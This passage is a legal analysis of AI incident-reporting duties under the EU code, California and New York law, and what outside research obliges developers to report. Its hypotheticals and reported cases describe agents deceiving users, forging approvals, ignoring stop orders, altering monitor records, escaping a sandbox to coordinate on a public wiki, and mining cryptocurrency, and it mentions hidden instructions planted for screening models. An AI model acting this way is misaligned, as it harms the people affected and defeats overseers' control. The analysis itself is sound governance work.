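A signatory must reassess its framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or its adherence to the framework. The code's examples include safety measures that have become much less effective and near misses that suggest a model's risks are unacceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must reassess the framework every 12 months. If a reassessment shows that the framework needs changing, the signatory must update it without undue delay and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving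 it.

Similarly, a signatory must update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. The examples include developments that cast serious doubt on whether the company's tests predict how the model behaves outside testing, a description that closely fits academic work.

Suppose a signatory's Model Report relies on a test in which the model tampered with activity logs in one run out of 1,000. A university group then publishes a paper reporting a tampering rate of 12 percent and showing that the model had recognized the company's test as a test. Nobody has suffered harm, so the deadlines for incident reports do not apply. But the company now has good reason to think its assessment is wrong, and it should complete an updated report within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of that reason.

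Updating a Model Report may take more work than reporting an incident, because grounds for an update also require a new full risk assessment, although the company can keep the parts that are still sound. It may have to design new tests, decide again whether the risks are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. An initial incident report is much shorter and can have gaps.

A paper about a competitor's model can have the same effect. The examples for both documents include near misses involving a "similar model", meaning one that the signatory assumes has much the same capabilities and tendencies. If researchers find that a competitor's hospital assistant nearly gave a fatal dose, a signatory with a similar model may have to reassess its own. It does not have to report an incident, because the reporting duty concerns harm involving its own model.

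When signatories identify a model's risks, they must also take account of relevant findings that the AI Office or its scientific panel publishes or sends them. The same applies to findings from other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. This duty does not cover university papers themselves, but if one of these bodies repeats a paper's relevant findings, signatories must take account of them.

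The American states leave more of this to the developer. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year, and the framework must cover when the developer will revisit it, including any criteria that trigger an update. A paper can trigger an update if those criteria include credible outside research, but it may not if they mention only new model releases.

### Whether overlooking a paper breaches the code or moves the deadline

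Suppose the company whose model was involved in the patient's death in Lyon has signed the code but assigns nobody to review research. The preprint appears on 1 February 2027, and the head of safety first hears of it on 1 March, when a reporter calls. Her team matches the request identifiers that afternoon. A weekly review would have found the paper by 8 February.

The company has broken its promise in Measure 9.1, because it had no process for reviewing this kind of source. The code still gives it 10 days to report the death, counted from when it became aware of its model's involvement, so the initial report is due on 11 March. If the AI Office counted instead from the day a proper review would have found the preprint, the report would have been due on 18 February.

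The AI Office would have some basis for using the earlier date. EU data protection authorities expect companies to investigate tips promptly and rely on a separate legal duty to detect breaches, and Measure 9.1 could serve as that duty here. But those authorities were writing mainly about tips a company had already received, and the drafters of the code could have written "should have become aware" in Measure 9.3 if they had wanted that. It is more natural to treat the missing review as one breach and any delay after 1 March as another.

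A company that runs a sensible weekly review and still misses the preprint has probably not breached Measure 9.1, because the measure requires a review but does not require it to find every relevant paper. This makes the measure easier to enforce than a rule based on constructive knowledge. The AI Office can ask to see the company's search terms, schedule and staff instructions without deciding which day somebody should have noticed a particular paper.

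The review also creates evidence of when the company became aware. Signatories must record their risk management processes and key decisions to show the AI Office that they follow the code. If those records show that a reviewer marked the preprint "urgent, matches our logs" on 3 February, the company will struggle to claim that it became aware in March. A signatory that reads research carefully will therefore have earlier deadlines, and the AI Office will find them easier to prove.

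A provider that has not signed the code has made none of these promises, but Article 55 of the AI Act still requires it to "keep track of" relevant information about serious incidents. That usually involves more than waiting for others to mention them. The provider could use a method other than the code's, such as paying an outside firm to look for incidents. If it had no method, the Commission could cite the code as evidence of what similar companies considered feasible.

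### California and New York have no express duty

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) does not require developers to read research, search for reports of harm or follow social media. In its findings, the Legislature wrote that timely incident reports enable "the government to monitor" emerging risks. It thus gave the task of monitoring to the state and assumed that developers would supply the information. The New York State Legislature included almost the same finding in its act and also imposed no duty to search.

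The requirement that developers publish a contact channel comes closest to a duty to monitor outside research, but it doesn't cover a preprint that nobody sends to the developer. The public can also report incidents directly to regulators through channels such as the Cal OES portal, which suggests that legislators expected some outside findings to reach the government without going through the developer.

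New York's office, DIGIT, might be able to add a monitoring duty by regulation. Its rulemaking power extends to publication requirements, so it could probably require a company to disclose which outside sources it checks. A requirement to check particular sources would be easier to challenge, because it would regulate how the company works rather than what it reports or publishes.

### How a developer's own framework can create a duty

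The indirect route to a monitoring duty runs through the framework that large developers must publish. It has the following steps:

1. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents".
2. The developer decides how it will identify them. It can choose to include outside research.
3. Once it has published that choice, it must act on it.
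4. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for failing to comply with its own framework.

This is why METR describes the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding. Both states' bans on misleading statements also cover what large developers say about their compliance, so a developer that tells the public it is following its framework after it has stopped reading outside reports may commit a second violation.

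How far a developer must monitor outside research depends on the wording of its promise. The table shows four possible promises and what would follow under each if a company overlooked the preprint about falsified records that appeared on Monday 1 February 2027.

| Promise in the framework | What the company must do | If it overlooked the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| It identifies incidents through its own logs and tests | Use its logs and tests | No breach |
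| It may consult public sources | Nothing definite | No breach |
| It monitors credible public reports | Run some form of monitoring | Breach if it had none, arguable if its monitoring was poor |
| Its safety team reviews new papers about its models every week | Review them weekly | Breach if nobody had carried out a review by 8 February |

Even the last promise, of weekly reviews, does not change the reporting deadline on the best reading of either law. Suppose the company skips its reviews and does not read the preprint until 15 March, when the identifiers in it immediately confirm the episode. The company breached its framework in February, but its incident report is due on 18 March in New York and 30 March in California. If a California court instead asked what a diligent developer would have discovered, the promise of weekly reviews would be a natural measure of diligence.

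A developer has little legal reason to choose the fourth promise over the first, because a more precise description of its monitoring makes it easier for an Attorney General to prove that it fell short. The developer can also drop a promise later, but it must publish a materially changed framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Researchers and reporters can then ask why it no longer plans to monitor outside research.

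California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the listed subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A sentence saying that the company takes incident reports seriously might meet California's requirement but probably not New York's. Neither state's wording requires the description to cover research papers.

Both states also require frameworks to address how the company incorporates international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If most large developers start reviewing outside research because the EU code calls for it, a regulator could argue that American frameworks should include the practice too. That argument is weak, because commitments under a European code do not prove an industry consensus, and a company could explain in its framework why it uses a different method.

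Anthropic says its published Frontier Compliance Framework covers risks from cyberattacks, weapons capable of mass casualties, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. For outside findings, how any company's framework provides for identifying incidents matters more than how it provides for responding to them, because a company with an excellent response plan may still have no reliable way of hearing about incidents.

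METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the perspective of an imaginary developer, has a section on monitoring after release, with parts on monitoring methods and independent external assessors. A large developer that published a similar section in its California framework would make its chosen methods enforceable in that state, even if it had written them mainly for Europe.

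This route doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited the framework requirement to large developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in annual revenue must report the incidents it discovers, but it doesn't have to publish a plan for discovering them.

### Why a monitoring duty might be needed

The main argument for a duty to monitor is that rules based on actual knowledge give companies a reason not to look. Suppose two developers release similar models, and published outside research shows that each model escaped a hospital's control and injured a patient. The first company has four people who read research. They find the paper on its model within a week, and the company then has three days to report to New York or risk a penalty for filing late. The second company has no such staff and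 never learns of its incident, so it never has to report.

This incentive may be weak in practice. A developer has other reasons to learn about its model's faults, such as avoiding lawsuits, keeping customers and making the next version safer. But those reasons mostly favour learning about a fault eventually, while the reporting laws are meant to get incidents reported quickly. Those reasons also do little to make a company read past an abstract when finishing the paper might start a three-day deadline.

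A second argument is that outsiders often find what developers miss. Researchers outside OpenAI found the agents on the German wiki after two months of posts, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its own systems. GovAI concludes from the recent incidents that current regimes have important gaps in how they help people discover such events, but none of its seven recommendations would require developers to read outside research. The recommendation that would affect such reading most is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses, which would make many more papers relevant and make ignoring them riskier.

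Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the related criticism that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. If the state depends on public reports to catch violations, it is odd to let the developer disregard them. The developer is also usually the only party that can compare a paper with its logs, and it may have deleted those logs by the time it learns of the paper.

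### Objections to a monitoring duty

The most obvious objection to a monitoring duty is the volume of research. Nobody can read every AI paper, and a court reviewing a missed incident may forget how many irrelevant papers appeared in the same week. A duty could reduce this problem by covering only publications that name the company's models or products and describe actual harm. That would leave out most work on how models behave in tests. It would also miss some reports of real incidents, such as the first newspaper stories about the death in Lyon, which didn't identify the model.

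False claims are a greater problem on social media, where anyone can invent a screenshot. Critics or competitors could also flood a company with accusations to use up its investigators' time. But a company required to review claims would not have to believe them, and an investigator can quickly dismiss most false claims that contain no date, account details or model version. A well-made forgery takes longer, and a company that must check everything may reach the true report later than one that can choose which claims to check.

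A monitoring duty could also lead to over-reporting, because a company that reads more claims may send more doubtful cases to the state as a precaution. But the duty would mainly increase the number of claims a company compares with the reporting threshold, without lowering the threshold itself. If regulators received too many weak reports, clearer guidance on what counts as an incident would help more than letting companies avoid the evidence.

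Cost matters most for smaller companies. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The EU code similarly allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized providers where proportionate. A state could apply a monitoring duty only to large developers, as California already does with frameworks. A few research staff are not a serious expense for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

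A more general objection is that lawmakers don't yet know which methods work. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, which lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies the power to check it. A law that listed databases and search intervals would fit that approach poorly and could soon be out of date. The law could instead require developers to have a monitoring process, publish it and let someone verify it, which would fit much better.

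That kind of requirement is also the best answer to the incentive problem. Reporting deadlines would still depend on what a company knows, but a company that avoided outside research would face a separate penalty. The EU code already separates the duty to report from the duty to review outside research, though it gives little detail on how thorough a review must be.

California may set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies. The Governor's November 2026 recommendations propose this and would also have the state require independent verification. The state could then require every framework to cover outside research, so companies would no longer gain by making vague promises. The governor has also told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws, one on independent organizations that assess AI systems and the other on a registry of AI auditors. An auditor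 could check whether a company carries out the weekly review it promised.

### How automated screening changes what is reasonable

A developer can now use a language model to do most of the first reading. The program would collect each day's preprints, posts and news stories and search them for the names of the company's models and of products built on them. It would then send any accounts of specific events to a person, with the relevant passages marked.

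Screening papers with a program could save a lot of time. Suppose 1,000 new papers appear in a day. A person who spends five minutes on each needs about 83 hours. If a program passes on 20 papers and a person spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes five hours. A large developer can hardly argue that this makes checking for papers about its own models impractical, especially if it sells models that read and summarize documents.

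Under the EU code, cheaper screening can directly raise the standard signatories must meet. According to the recitals, they will often have to match "the state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A weekly manual search might have been appropriate in 2025 but inadequate once competitors screened papers daily. The code also requires effort in proportion to the risk, so a signatory would not need the newest tool for every source.

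The same change has less effect in California and New York. Cheap screening makes it easier to argue that a careful company would have found a paper, but that matters only if a court accepts constructive knowledge or the company promised in its framework to look for such papers. A company that made no promise could leave the tool switched off and, on the best reading of both laws, owe no report until a person learned of the incident by other means.

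Screening greatly weakens the objection about volume, but it does not make the accounts it finds much easier to check. An engineer may still need days to trace a vague one through the logs. The objection about false claims may become stronger, because language models also make it easier to write convincing false reports. A developer could start with accounts that include dates, request identifiers or an identified victim, and record why it set the others aside.

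The program can also miss relevant papers. If it searches only for a model's official name, it will overlook a paper that uses a hospital's brand name for the model. A document may contain hidden instructions for the screening model to ignore it. The deception category poses another problem because a developer might use a model to screen papers in which that same model is accused of hiding its activity. A careful developer would use a different model for that work and have people read a random sample of the papers it rejects.

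## Preprints, blog posts and social media reports put to the test

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the EU code and sells its models in California, New York and Europe. In the spring of 2027, four claims about those models appear. For each one, the developer has to ask what happened, what it knows about it, how sure it needs to be and whose knowledge counts. On the best reading of each law, California's 15 days start when the company knows the facts, New York's 72 hours start when it has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, and the EU code's periods start when it becomes aware that its model was involved.

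### A preprint about a simulated pharmacy

On 6 April a university group posts a preprint about a released model that ran an imaginary pharmacy. The researchers told the model that orders were late and that certain drugs needed a pharmacist's approval. In 90 of 300 runs, the model forged the approval.

No reporting deadline starts under any of the three regimes. Nobody took a drug, so there was no injury under the American rules and no serious incident under the European ones. The only American category that doesn't require harm is deception of the developer, and it doesn't apply because the model deceived a fictional pharmacist.

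Being certain of an experimental result does not make it a reportable incident. If the developer's safety team repeats the experiment and gets forged approvals in 31 percent of runs, it can be very confident that the model has this tendency, but the result does not show that an incident has occurred. The signatory may still have to revise its Model Report for the AI Office, which is a separate duty.

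The answer changes if the team searches its records and finds, on 20 April, that the model forged an approval at a real pharmacy and a customer nearly died after taking the drug. That is serious harm to a person's health, and the EU report is due on 5 May. The 15 days run from the team's discovery, because the team used the preprint only to decide what to look for. In California and New York, it is arguable whether a pharmacy has lost control of a model that gets around one of the pharmacy's checks.

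### A preprint with logs of a real injury

On Wednesday 5 May another group posts a preprint about an accident on 12 April. An agent running on the developer's model was operating machines in a furniture factory. A supervisor ordered it to stop, but it kept a press moving and a worker lost a hand. The factory gave the researchers its logs, and the preprint reproduces them with the model version and the request identifiers.

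The agent ignored an order to stop, which is about as clear an example of "loss of control" as that undefined phrase allows, and it caused a bodily injury. The accident also counts as a serious incident in Europe. The remaining questions are when the company knew and who knew.

| Report | Incident team reads the preprint on 5 May and matches the identifiers on 6 May | Nobody reads it until 14 June, and the team matches the identifiers on 15 June |
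|---|---|---|
| New York | Saturday 8 May | Thursday 17 June |
| California | Friday 21 May | Wednesday 30 June |
| EU code | Friday 21 May | Wednesday 30 June |

If the company leaves the paper unread for 40 days, every deadline falls 40 days later. New York's office could receive its report 66 days after the accident, even though the evidence was public for most of that time. If other factories use the same agent and the company discovers that someone there is in imminent danger, it must also warn an authority within 24 hours.

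A regulator has some grounds to challenge the delay. On the widest reading of California's law, a careful company might have found the paper by 12 May and confirmed it on 13 May, so the report would be due on 28 May. In Europe, a signatory with nobody reviewing research has broken a separate commitment, regardless of when it reported the incident. The regulator's grounds are weakest under New York's law, because the company had learned nothing about the incident.

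The company may also lose the evidence because of the delay. If it deletes its logs after 30 days, the records of 12 April are gone on 12 May, so a team could check the identifiers if it read the paper on 5 May but not on 14 June. In New York the published logs would probably support a reasonable belief even without that check. In California the company could truthfully say that it doesn't know whether the logs are genuine, at least until it has asked the factory.

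Whether a paper counts as "unread" can be disputed. Perhaps a member of the incident team saw the title on 5 May, saved the paper to a reading list and forgot it. A title about an injured worker, with no model version or date, is hardly enough for a reasonable belief. The regulator would reply that someone whose job is to open such papers has what the Restatement, in imputing an agent's knowledge, calls "reason to know" their contents. The company's best response is that New York's act refers to facts the developer has learned, and the team member had not yet learned them.

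### A blog post with transcripts but no harm

On Monday 10 May a security firm publishes 40 transcripts on its blog. In each, a coding agent deletes files that its user told it to keep, then tells the user they are still there. The firm used its own computers and dummy files. An engineer at the agent's developer follows the steps and gets the same result within an hour.

This is better evidence than most preprints contain, but it does not start the reporting period. The agent lied to its user, not to its developer, nobody was injured, and the loss of dummy files is not serious harm to property.

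The case is much harder to decide if the transcripts come from a real customer's work and show the agent altering the activity record that the developer's monitor reads. That could count as deceiving the developer outside an evaluation. Reporting would then depend on whether the behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer would point out that the agent was covering up only a deleted file. A regulator would answer that an agent able to alter the record could cover up something far worse. Neither statute gives a way to decide between these arguments.

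A later edit to the post can also start a reporting period. Suppose that on 24 May the firm adds a paragraph about a clinic where the agent deleted a patient's allergy record and told staff it was intact, and the patient nearly died of a drug reaction. The post is still dated 10 May, but the developer's staff who read the first version learned nothing about the clinic. If the developer's incident team returns to the post on 7 June and finds the addition convincing, the EU report is due on 22 June. A regulator who sees the post later might assume the developer had known since 10 May, so the developer should save a copy of the post when it first reads it.

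### An anonymous screenshot alleging a death

On Tuesday 1 June an anonymous account posts a screenshot in which a chatbot tells someone to double the dose of a heart drug. The poster claims in the caption that their uncle followed the advice and died. The post includes no name, date or model version.

In California and New York, a company can decide whether the event would be reportable before it checks whether the screenshot is genuine. Even if every word is true, one death from bad advice is probably not a critical safety incident. Nobody stole the model's weights or lost control of the model, the model did not deceive its developer, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The company therefore owes neither state a report.

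In Europe a single death is enough, so the evidence matters. Suppose it arrives in stages:

1. On 1 June a member of the incident team sees the post. She knows only that a stranger has made a claim.
2. On 3 June she searches the company's logs for the words in the screenshot and finds the conversation. The company now knows that its model gave the advice, but not that anyone died.
3. On 9 June a lawyer for the family sends a death certificate and the hospital's notes.

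The 10 days started on 9 June at the latest, which makes the report due by 19 June. The AI Office could argue that it was due by 13 June, because the genuine conversation made the rest of the post believable and the code requires a report when a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The company would answer that it could not be aware of its model's involvement in a death before it knew that someone had died. The company's reading is the better one, but a signatory that found the conversation and then did not try to contact the poster would be in a weak position.

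### What the medium changes

The same deadlines would have applied if the anonymous account had posted the factory's logs, because the identifiers would have matched the company's records as they did in the preprint. If the university group had published the screenshot in a preprint, still without a name or date, the company would have learned little more but would have had named people to ask.

None of the rules that require a report once a developer knows of an incident mention where the information was published. The EU code names research papers and social media posts as places to look for incidents, but doesn't use them to test whether a developer is aware of one. The medium matters as evidence of how credible a claim is and who has seen it. A claim is more credible when named researchers risk their reputations on it and when it comes with logs, which a preprint usually has room for.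 An employee's public reply or an acknowledgement from the security inbox can prove, to the minute, a time by which someone at the developer had seen the claim.

A respectable source can still be wrong about the details a developer needs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. Its entry on the German wiki, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), has a machine-written summary that dates the events to spring 2024, two years too early. A developer that searched its 2024 logs would find nothing and might dismiss a true report. The summary also classes the episode as harm to property, which is one of the EU's categories of serious incident, but that classification doesn't determine whether the episode legally qualifies as one.

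### The German wiki

The wiki incident is the best real example of an outside finding followed by confirmation of a formal report. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the finding on 4 September 2026 (Willison, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, 2026). They had come across the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized behaviour by AI agents, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, 2026).

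OpenAI had given the agents a timed task that involved looking things up on the web, with permission to read the internet but not to write to it. The agents found a way to post on DseWiki, a site for German-speaking programmers, and used it to exchange answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits, somewhat fewer than the roughly 18,000 posts in their published analysis. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, an Ars Technica article, adds that the agents used 3,700 names over six weeks, and that the researchers acknowledge they don't fully understand what the agents did.

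The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) dates the incident to May, but most of the activity came later. According to the timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the agents first probed a wiki on 11 May and first managed to post on DseWiki on 24 May. Activity peaked from 16 to 22 June, when the agents were contending with an administrator who was deleting their pages.

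#### When OpenAI knew

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI did not disclose in its public statement what it had known or when it had learned of the incident. The other evidence points to several dates.

The earliest date is 21 or 22 June. Mowshowitz's timeline shows visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses on both days, and the agents' activity dying out on 22 June. The researchers told Reuters that they saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees. An internet address doesn't show what a visitor's job is, and the visits could in principle have been automated. But the sudden end to the posting suggests that somebody at the company understood what was happening and stopped it.

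Two people familiar with the matter were less precise about the date, telling Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which could mean June or August. Four people also said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. If the four are right, some of the company's investigators already knew enough to want to look further.

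The latest plausible date for OpenAI's awareness is the day before publication. A spokesperson complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let OpenAI see the report in advance. But Reuters also wrote that OpenAI had analysed material on Thursday 3 September and disputed an outside expert's view that the agents had attempted a hack. The company had evidently learned at least part of the finding from a reporter's questions before it was published online.

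Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that nobody noticed until late August. That is hard to reconcile with the visits in June, and the administrator who was deleting pages that month had certainly noticed something.

#### When OpenAI reported

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed OpenAI's incident report on 7 September but did not disclose when the company had sent it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. OpenAI could therefore have filed it in the three days after publication or well before. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, raised the second possibility by publicly asking whether OpenAI had been answering the EU while stonewalling Congress. Nobody outside the company and the Commission can currently tell whether the researchers' work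 prompted the report.

The missing dates decide whether the report was on time, assuming that one of the code's deadlines applied at all.

| If OpenAI became aware on | Due as a serious cybersecurity breach (5 days) | Due as other serious harm (15 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June, when the activity stopped | 27 June | 7 July |
| 14 August, three weeks before publication | 19 August | 29 August |
| 3 September, when it analysed the material | 8 September | 18 September |

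A report that arrived by 7 September met the deadline in the last row. It met the deadlines in the first two rows only if OpenAI sent it well before the researchers published. Nolan attributes deadlines of two and 15 days to Article 55 of the AI Act, but they come from the code. The Act itself requires reporting without undue delay, and a delay of two and a half months would be hard to defend if the incident was serious.

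#### Whether the event qualified

It is harder to say whether the incident was serious in the legal sense. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Regnier telling reporters that "we have seen many losses of control recently", but losing control of a model is not in itself one of the harms in the Act's definition. Lukasz Olejnik, a visiting senior research fellow at King's College London, considered the agents' tampering with the site a hacking attempt, a description OpenAI rejected. A hacking attempt would be closer to the code's cybersecurity class.

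According to The Next Web, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model had not followed its developers' intentions, and the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. The misalignment label probably affected which staff handled the wiki case and how quickly anyone thought about regulators. If the company knew the facts, the label does not change the reporting deadline. A developer that sends every misalignment case to a research team should make sure someone on that team knows the reporting categories.

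In California, only the deception category could apply, since nobody was hurt. The task was an ordinary search exercise and was not designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion for evaluations would not help OpenAI much. The agents also discussed how to mask their behaviour. But they did so to score better on a test, and it is difficult to see how that alone materially increased the risk of catastrophe. New York's act was not yet in force.

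#### One publication and many websites

Volunteers began finding more sites within hours of the report's release, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number at 12 by 9 September. Agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. At Vanderbilt University, they requested one news page tens of thousands of times and left a user's access key in a public log.

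The code does not specify whether this is one incident or 13. If the same group of agents did it all during the same task, OpenAI could reasonably add the new sites to its first report in its next update, due within four weeks. The exposed key is different because it put a particular person's account at risk. If that was a serious breach by itself, it needed its own report, and the five days ran from when OpenAI linked the exposure to its agents.

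The Commission has not announced any step against OpenAI over the wiki, and the formal investigations that Stanciuc described as possible in December concern agents that hacked companies.

### A collection of social media posts

Some outside studies cover hundreds of events at once. In *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 180,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified almost 700 incidents related to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its users or developers did not intend. The monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period, but the researchers found no catastrophic incidents.

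Verification was limited because the researchers worked from what users chose to post and, as outsiders, could not compare transcripts with a developer's logs. A developer can make that comparison if the post contains enough detail and the logs still exist, so the collection is more useful to the companies it covers than to a regulator trying to prove that a particular event occurred.

A fivefold rise is a trend and doesn't trigger a reporting deadline, but individual entries might. Suppose a similar collection in 2027 has 700 entries, of which 60 concern one developer's models, and three of those describe an agent that escaped its user's control and injured someone. The developer has three possible incidents, each with its own deadline. If an investigator reads all three accounts on the same morning and finds them convincing, three New York reports are due 72 hours later.

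If a court treated each of the three missing reports as a separate violation, a large developer's maximum penalty would be $3 million in California. In New York it could be $7 million, with $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two.

It is harder to decide what someone who downloads the collection has learned. An employee who reads the summary and looks at the chart knows that almost 700 incidents exist, but not what happened in entry 412, so under New York's wording she has not learned the facts of that entry. Her position is weaker if she filters the file by her company's name and sees "user injured" beside three entries, because she then has an obvious reason to open them, and choosing not to could look like wilful blindness.

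Weak accounts can strengthen one another. A single screenshot of an agent ignoring an order to stop might be a forgery. Twenty from unconnected users, all showing the same unusual wording, are much harder to dismiss, and a developer that has read them may have a reasonable belief that an injury described in one of them occurred. But the other accounts must make that particular injury more believable, and showing that the model often ignores orders doesn't establish that it hurt someone on a given occasion.

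### A developer's own paper

Sometimes the developer itself publishes an account of the incident. *Let It Flow*, a paper that a team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba posted at the end of December 2025, is mostly about how the team trained an agent called ROME. One passage describes how the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a break-in, but then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the agent was responsible. ROME had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, without being instructed to do either.

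Alibaba's own staff made this finding, so it is not an outside one. The people who compared the records knew the facts before they wrote the paper, and investigating the alerts was part of their work. The publication date is only the latest day the company could have learned of them. If an incident is reportable, a developer that waits for its paper to be ready before reporting it will almost certainly be late.

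When the firewall alerts came in, the team knew about a security problem but not about the model's role in it. Under the EU code, the reporting period would have started only when the team learned of that role from the comparison. In New York, it could have started a little sooner if the alerts and a partial match already supported a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred.

None of the three regimes appears to have required a report from Alibaba. The paper describes no injury, and ROME is too small to reach the regimes' computing thresholds. It has about 30 billion parameters and comes from the Qwen3 family, whose models Alibaba trained on about 36 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took at most about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the American one of 10^26.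 California's law also took effect after the paper appeared.

The same paper would have been an outside finding for another company if the team had built its agent on that company's openly released model. The company would have learned about the behaviour by reading the paper. It would have had no logs of its own to check and would have had to ask the team for theirs.

OpenAI has since made publications of this kind routine. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour that the company had observed over the previous six months. The framework is voluntary and does not replace a report to a regulator. If staff had recognized one of the six as a reportable incident in April, the legal deadline would have passed long before September.

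### The outcomes compared

The table shows whether each case is likely to start a reporting clock. For the four invented claims, the answers apply to a large frontier developer that has signed the EU code.

| Case | California | New York | European Union | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint about a simulated pharmacy | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | It describes a tendency, and the person deceived was imaginary |
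| Preprint with logs of a factory injury, read promptly | Likely | Likely | Likely | The evidence identifies the event and the model, and the incident team has read it |
| The same preprint during 40 days unread | Unlikely, unless a court counts constructive knowledge | Unlikely | Unlikely, though failing to review research may be a separate breach | Nobody whose knowledge counts knows of the injury |
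| Blog post with transcripts of dummy files | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | The agent deceived its user, and nobody suffered harm |
| Blog post showing that an agent altered its developer's records during real work | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unlikely | The American laws do not explain how to judge increased catastrophic risk |
| Anonymous screenshot alleging a death from bad advice | Unlikely, even if true | Unlikely, even if true | Unlikely at first, unsettled once the logs match, likely once the death is confirmed | One death counts in Europe but fits no American category |
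| German wiki | Unlikely | Not in force | Unsettled | No clear harm, and no public date for OpenAI's knowledge or its report |
| Collection of social media posts | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry | Each incident has its own clock, and a trend has none |
| Alibaba's paper on its own agent | Unlikely | Not in force | Unlikely | The model is below the size thresholds, and the paper describes no injury |
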